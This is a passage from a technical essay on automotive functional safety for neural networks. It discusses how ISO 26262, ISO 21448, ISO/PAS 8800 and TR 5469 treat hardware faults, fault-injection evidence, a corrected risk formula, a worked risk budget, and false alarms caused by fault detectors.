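ISO 26262 also covers systematic faults, which are design mistakes such as a programming error in the inference software. Such an error affects both the golden run and the faulty run, so an injection campaign cannot reveal it. Engineers need a fault-free test against the ground truth or an independent version of the software to find it.

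The standards divide hazards by cause. Researchers have inferred from this that engineers should keep separate statistics for faulty and fault-free runs. Ruospo and colleagues, for example, note that AI models are never completely accurate even without a fault, so they measure each fault against the fault-free (golden) run to avoid counting ordinary mistakes. Industry also keeps the assessments separate. Nvidia lists ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the newer documents on AI as separate items in the accreditation of its inspection lab for car makers and suppliers.

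### How the newer documents treat AI

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), keeps the same division for AI in cars. It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cases where the AI is not good enough. ISO's summary of the scope lists three sources of risk: insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

ISO/PAS 8800 also applies when the AI is a safety mechanism, so the small second network that Cano-Páez and colleagues trained to recognize corrupted outputs would need its own safety requirements if a car maker used it. According to its introduction, AI applications differ too much and change too fast for the document to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to build its own safety argument. The document's safety analysis concentrates on insufficient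 outputs, so it supplements ISO 26262 for hardware faults rather than replacing it.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers AI in safety functions in any industry. The certification company Nemko describes it as guidance without mandatory requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report's text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

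ISO 26262 recommends fault injection for checking that safety mechanisms work, most strongly at ASIL C and D, where a company that uses another method has to justify the choice. That recommendation applies to electronics in general. TR 5469 is less binding but more specific about neural networks. It encourages fault injection in simulations and suggests corrupting individual weights to imitate faults in the underlying hardware.

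The suggestion fits much of the software research, but the neutron experiments showed that a bit flip in a weight poorly represents a fault in a GPU's scheduler. A detector that catches 99% of bit flips in weights does not necessarily provide 99% diagnostic coverage for the whole chip. To calculate that figure, the engineer would have to average the detector's coverage across the parts of the chip, weighted by each part's fault rate, and count parts that no experiment reached as uncovered.

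TR 5469 also states that deep neural networks have shown low vulnerability to soft errors. Most injection campaigns have found the same, but low vulnerability may not be enough. At the rates assumed in earlier examples, an unprotected network has 10 FIT of critical errors, which would use up the ASIL D allowance for the whole system.

TR 5469 describes a monitor that checks for potentially unsafe outputs while the car is running, whether an internal or an external fault causes them, and switches to a simpler backup when it finds one. Developers are to consider which faults the monitor detects, how those faults appear, how well the monitor performs and what happens after an alarm. A monitor meant to catch both flipped bits and unfamiliar scenes needs a separate coverage figure for each, because detecting one well is little evidence that it will detect the other well.

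### Successors in preparation

ISO's catalogue marks ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. In March 2026 ISO abandoned a planned follow-up, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, and it is now preparing a new series of full international standards. The committee added *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, to its work programme on 7 October 2026. ISO lists a second part, on general requirements, at the same early stage.

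The scope of the new series refers only to "AI errors", whereas ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly includes random hardware errors. The definitions in Part 1 will determine whether a flipped bit in a network's weights counts as an AI error. Until a draft is available, it isn't safe to assume that the new series will cover the same errors as ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO began work on two supporting reports in June 2026. One, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, could affect how companies report error rates. In the other, ISO plans to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive examples. ISO 26262, the series on functional safety for road vehicles, also seems to be under revision, because work on a new version of its Part 9 began in October 2024.

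TR 5469 is to be succeeded by ISO/IEC TS 22440, which has three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to a project notice from DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial intelligence*). Part 2 would provide guidance, according to its proposal (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*). Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on a draft closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

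### A safety argument built on injection results

Geissler and colleagues show how injection results can support a safety case, using a prototype for image classifiers with range restriction. The overall objective is to reduce the risk from soft errors, and it has three subgoals: the system should detect harmful faults, repair their effects, and ensure that the remaining errors are no more severe than before. A diagram links each goal to experimental evidence and to its context, such as the dataset used to determine the normal ranges.

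Their risk formula, introduced earlier alongside the hazard rate, comes from a 2019 paper by Koopman and Osyk on testing autonomous vehicles on public roads:

P(loss) = P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))]

If P(mitigation) means the chance that the repair succeeds once the detector has caught the fault, a loss is avoided only when both steps work. The exact formula is then

P(loss) = P(failure) × [1 − P(detection) × P(mitigation)]

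The published bracket is larger by (1 − P(detection)) × (1 − P(mitigation)), which is never negative. It is therefore an upper bound.

| Detection | Mitigation | Published bracket | Exact bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.0200 | 0.0199 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 40% | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The difference is negligible for good protections, but when the two percentages add up to less than 100%, the published formula gives a loss a higher probability than the failure that causes it, which is impossible. The formula also overstates the benefit of a protection in a before-and-after comparison. According to the formula, going from no protection to 99% for both steps cuts the risk by a factor of 100, but the true factor is about 50.

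Which numbers go into the formula matters more than this. Geissler and colleagues associate P(detection) with the share of alarms that accompanied a silent error or an invalid number, but the formula needs the share of harmful faults that raised an alarm. For weight faults both shares are close to 100%, so confusing them makes little difference. For activation faults in VGG-16, the detector caught practically all harmful faults, but the share Geissler and colleagues use is only 83%, which would wrongly suggest that the detector missed 17% of them.

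They associate 1 − P(mitigation) with the rate of silent errors that remain when the protection is active. But this rate is per injected fault, and most injected faults are harmless even without protection. In ResNet-50, about 7% of flips in sign and exponent bits caused a silent error without protection, so by this measure the unprotected network already mitigates about 93% of them. The rate with protection active also includes errors that the detector missed, which the formula then adds a second time. It would be simpler to multiply the raw fault rate by the share of faults that still cause a critical error with the protection on.

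The researchers assign a severity of 1 to confusions that make a road user seem less vulnerable and 0 to all others, reasoning that the others usually make a vehicle more cautious. The 0 may be too generous, because a falsely detected pedestrian on a motorway can cause hard braking, which would count as a hazard in its own right under ISO 26262. A safety case would also have to show that the backup the researchers rely on after an invalid number works in time.

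### One combined risk budget

This example combines the results, using the same invented rates as before. Coverage here is the proportion of critical errors that the system both detects and handles, so it equals P(detection) × P(mitigation). The range for the raw fault rate is an engineering judgement, and the other ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Quantity | Evidence | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
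| Raw fault rate | Beam tests and supplier data | 1,000 FIT | 500 to 2,000 FIT |
| Critical share | 500 critical errors from 50,000 injected faults | 1.0% | 0.91% to 1.09% |
| Coverage | 495 of those 500 errors handled | 99.0% | 97.7% to 99.7% |
| Fault-free hazard rate | 10 hazardous errors in 10,000 hours | 1,000,000 FIT | 480,000 to 1,840,000 FIT |

The hazard rate due to hardware faults is

1,000 FIT × 1% × (1 − 99%) = 0.1 FIT

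The result ranges from about 0.01 FIT, with all three inputs at the favourable end of their ranges, to about 0.5 FIT, with all three at the unfavourable end. The fault-free rate is ten million times the central estimate, so it accounts for almost all of the total. To make the car safer overall, the company should improve the network or add another kind of sensor.

The most uncertain number in the hardware claim is the share of critical errors that the detector misses. It could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, a factor of about seven, because the estimate depends on only five misses. The raw fault rate is uncertain by a factor of four, and the share of faults that cause critical errors by a factor of only 1.2, so another 50,000 random injections to refine that share would add little. Testing the detector on 5,000 critical errors would narrow the range for missed errors to a factor of less than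 two if it missed 50 of them.

These ranges also apply only to the images in the campaign and the parts of the chip that the injector could reach.

The combined total is 1,000,000.1 FIT, which is a poor basis for a decision. If the team forgot the hardware term, the total would hardly change, but the company would have no evidence that it meets the 10 FIT target, which ISO 26262 does not relax for a better network. If the team forgot the fault-free term, the total would be 0.1 FIT, and the car would look extremely safe because nearly all of the danger had been left out.

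Leaving a term out of a sum treats it as zero, the most favourable value. If the missing value is a percentage, engineers can assume the worst instead. Without a coverage figure, they would have to assume that the detector catches nothing, which gives 10 FIT and just fails the ASIL D target. Without an injection campaign, they would also have to assume that every fault is critical, which gives 1,000 FIT. A raw fault rate or a fault-free hazard rate has no natural maximum, so engineers have to measure it or find a defensible upper limit.

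### Protections that create hazards of their own

The detector in the example reduces critical errors from 10 FIT to 0.1 FIT, a reduction of 9.9 FIT, or about one hazard per 100 million hours. If it causes hazards on fault-free hardware more often than that, the car becomes more dangerous overall, even though its figures under ISO 26262 improve.

Suppose every alarm makes the car stop, and one stop in 10,000 endangers someone, for instance because a lorry is following too closely. The detector then does more harm than good if it raises more than about one false alarm per 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing that it stays below this rate would take about 30,000 hours of fault-free driving with no false alarms.

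Stops after real faults are a much smaller problem. Even if the car stopped for every hardware fault, a rate of 1,000 FIT would mean one stop per million hours.

Repeating the inference before stopping the car helps mainly when a particle strike has corrupted an activation, because the second run will probably be clean and the car can carry on. If low sun pushed an activation above its bound, the same frame will push it above the bound again, and a corrupted weight would also raise the alarm twice. The computer could distinguish these two cases by reloading the weights and running a stored test image with a known output. If the test image raises no alarm and gives the correct output, the scene is the more likely cause.

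A false alarm caused by the sun involves no broken part, so it falls under ISO 21448, even though engineers installed the detector to satisfy ISO 26262. Both teams can miss this hazard, because the hardware team may record a stop as a safe outcome and the perception team may test the network with the detector switched off. The fault-free tests therefore have to use the software that will run in the car, with every protection active.

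The same applies to a protection that reduces accuracy. In the example, an increase of one part in 100,000 in the fault-free hazard rate would cancel the benefit. Fleet testing could never detect such a change, because it measures the rate only to within a factor of about two. Engineers can avoid this problem by comparing the network's outputs on the same footage with and without the protection. If the protection intervenes only when a value is out of bounds, they should have few differing frames to inspect. But fault-aware training can shift the output slightly in every frame, so the company would have to repeat its fault-free validation for the new network.

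Neither claim automatically covers a fault that occurs in difficult conditions. ISO 21448 work already produces a list of triggering conditions, such as glare, fog and partly hidden pedestrians. The hardware team can use footage of these conditions to measure the critical share and coverage for each one.
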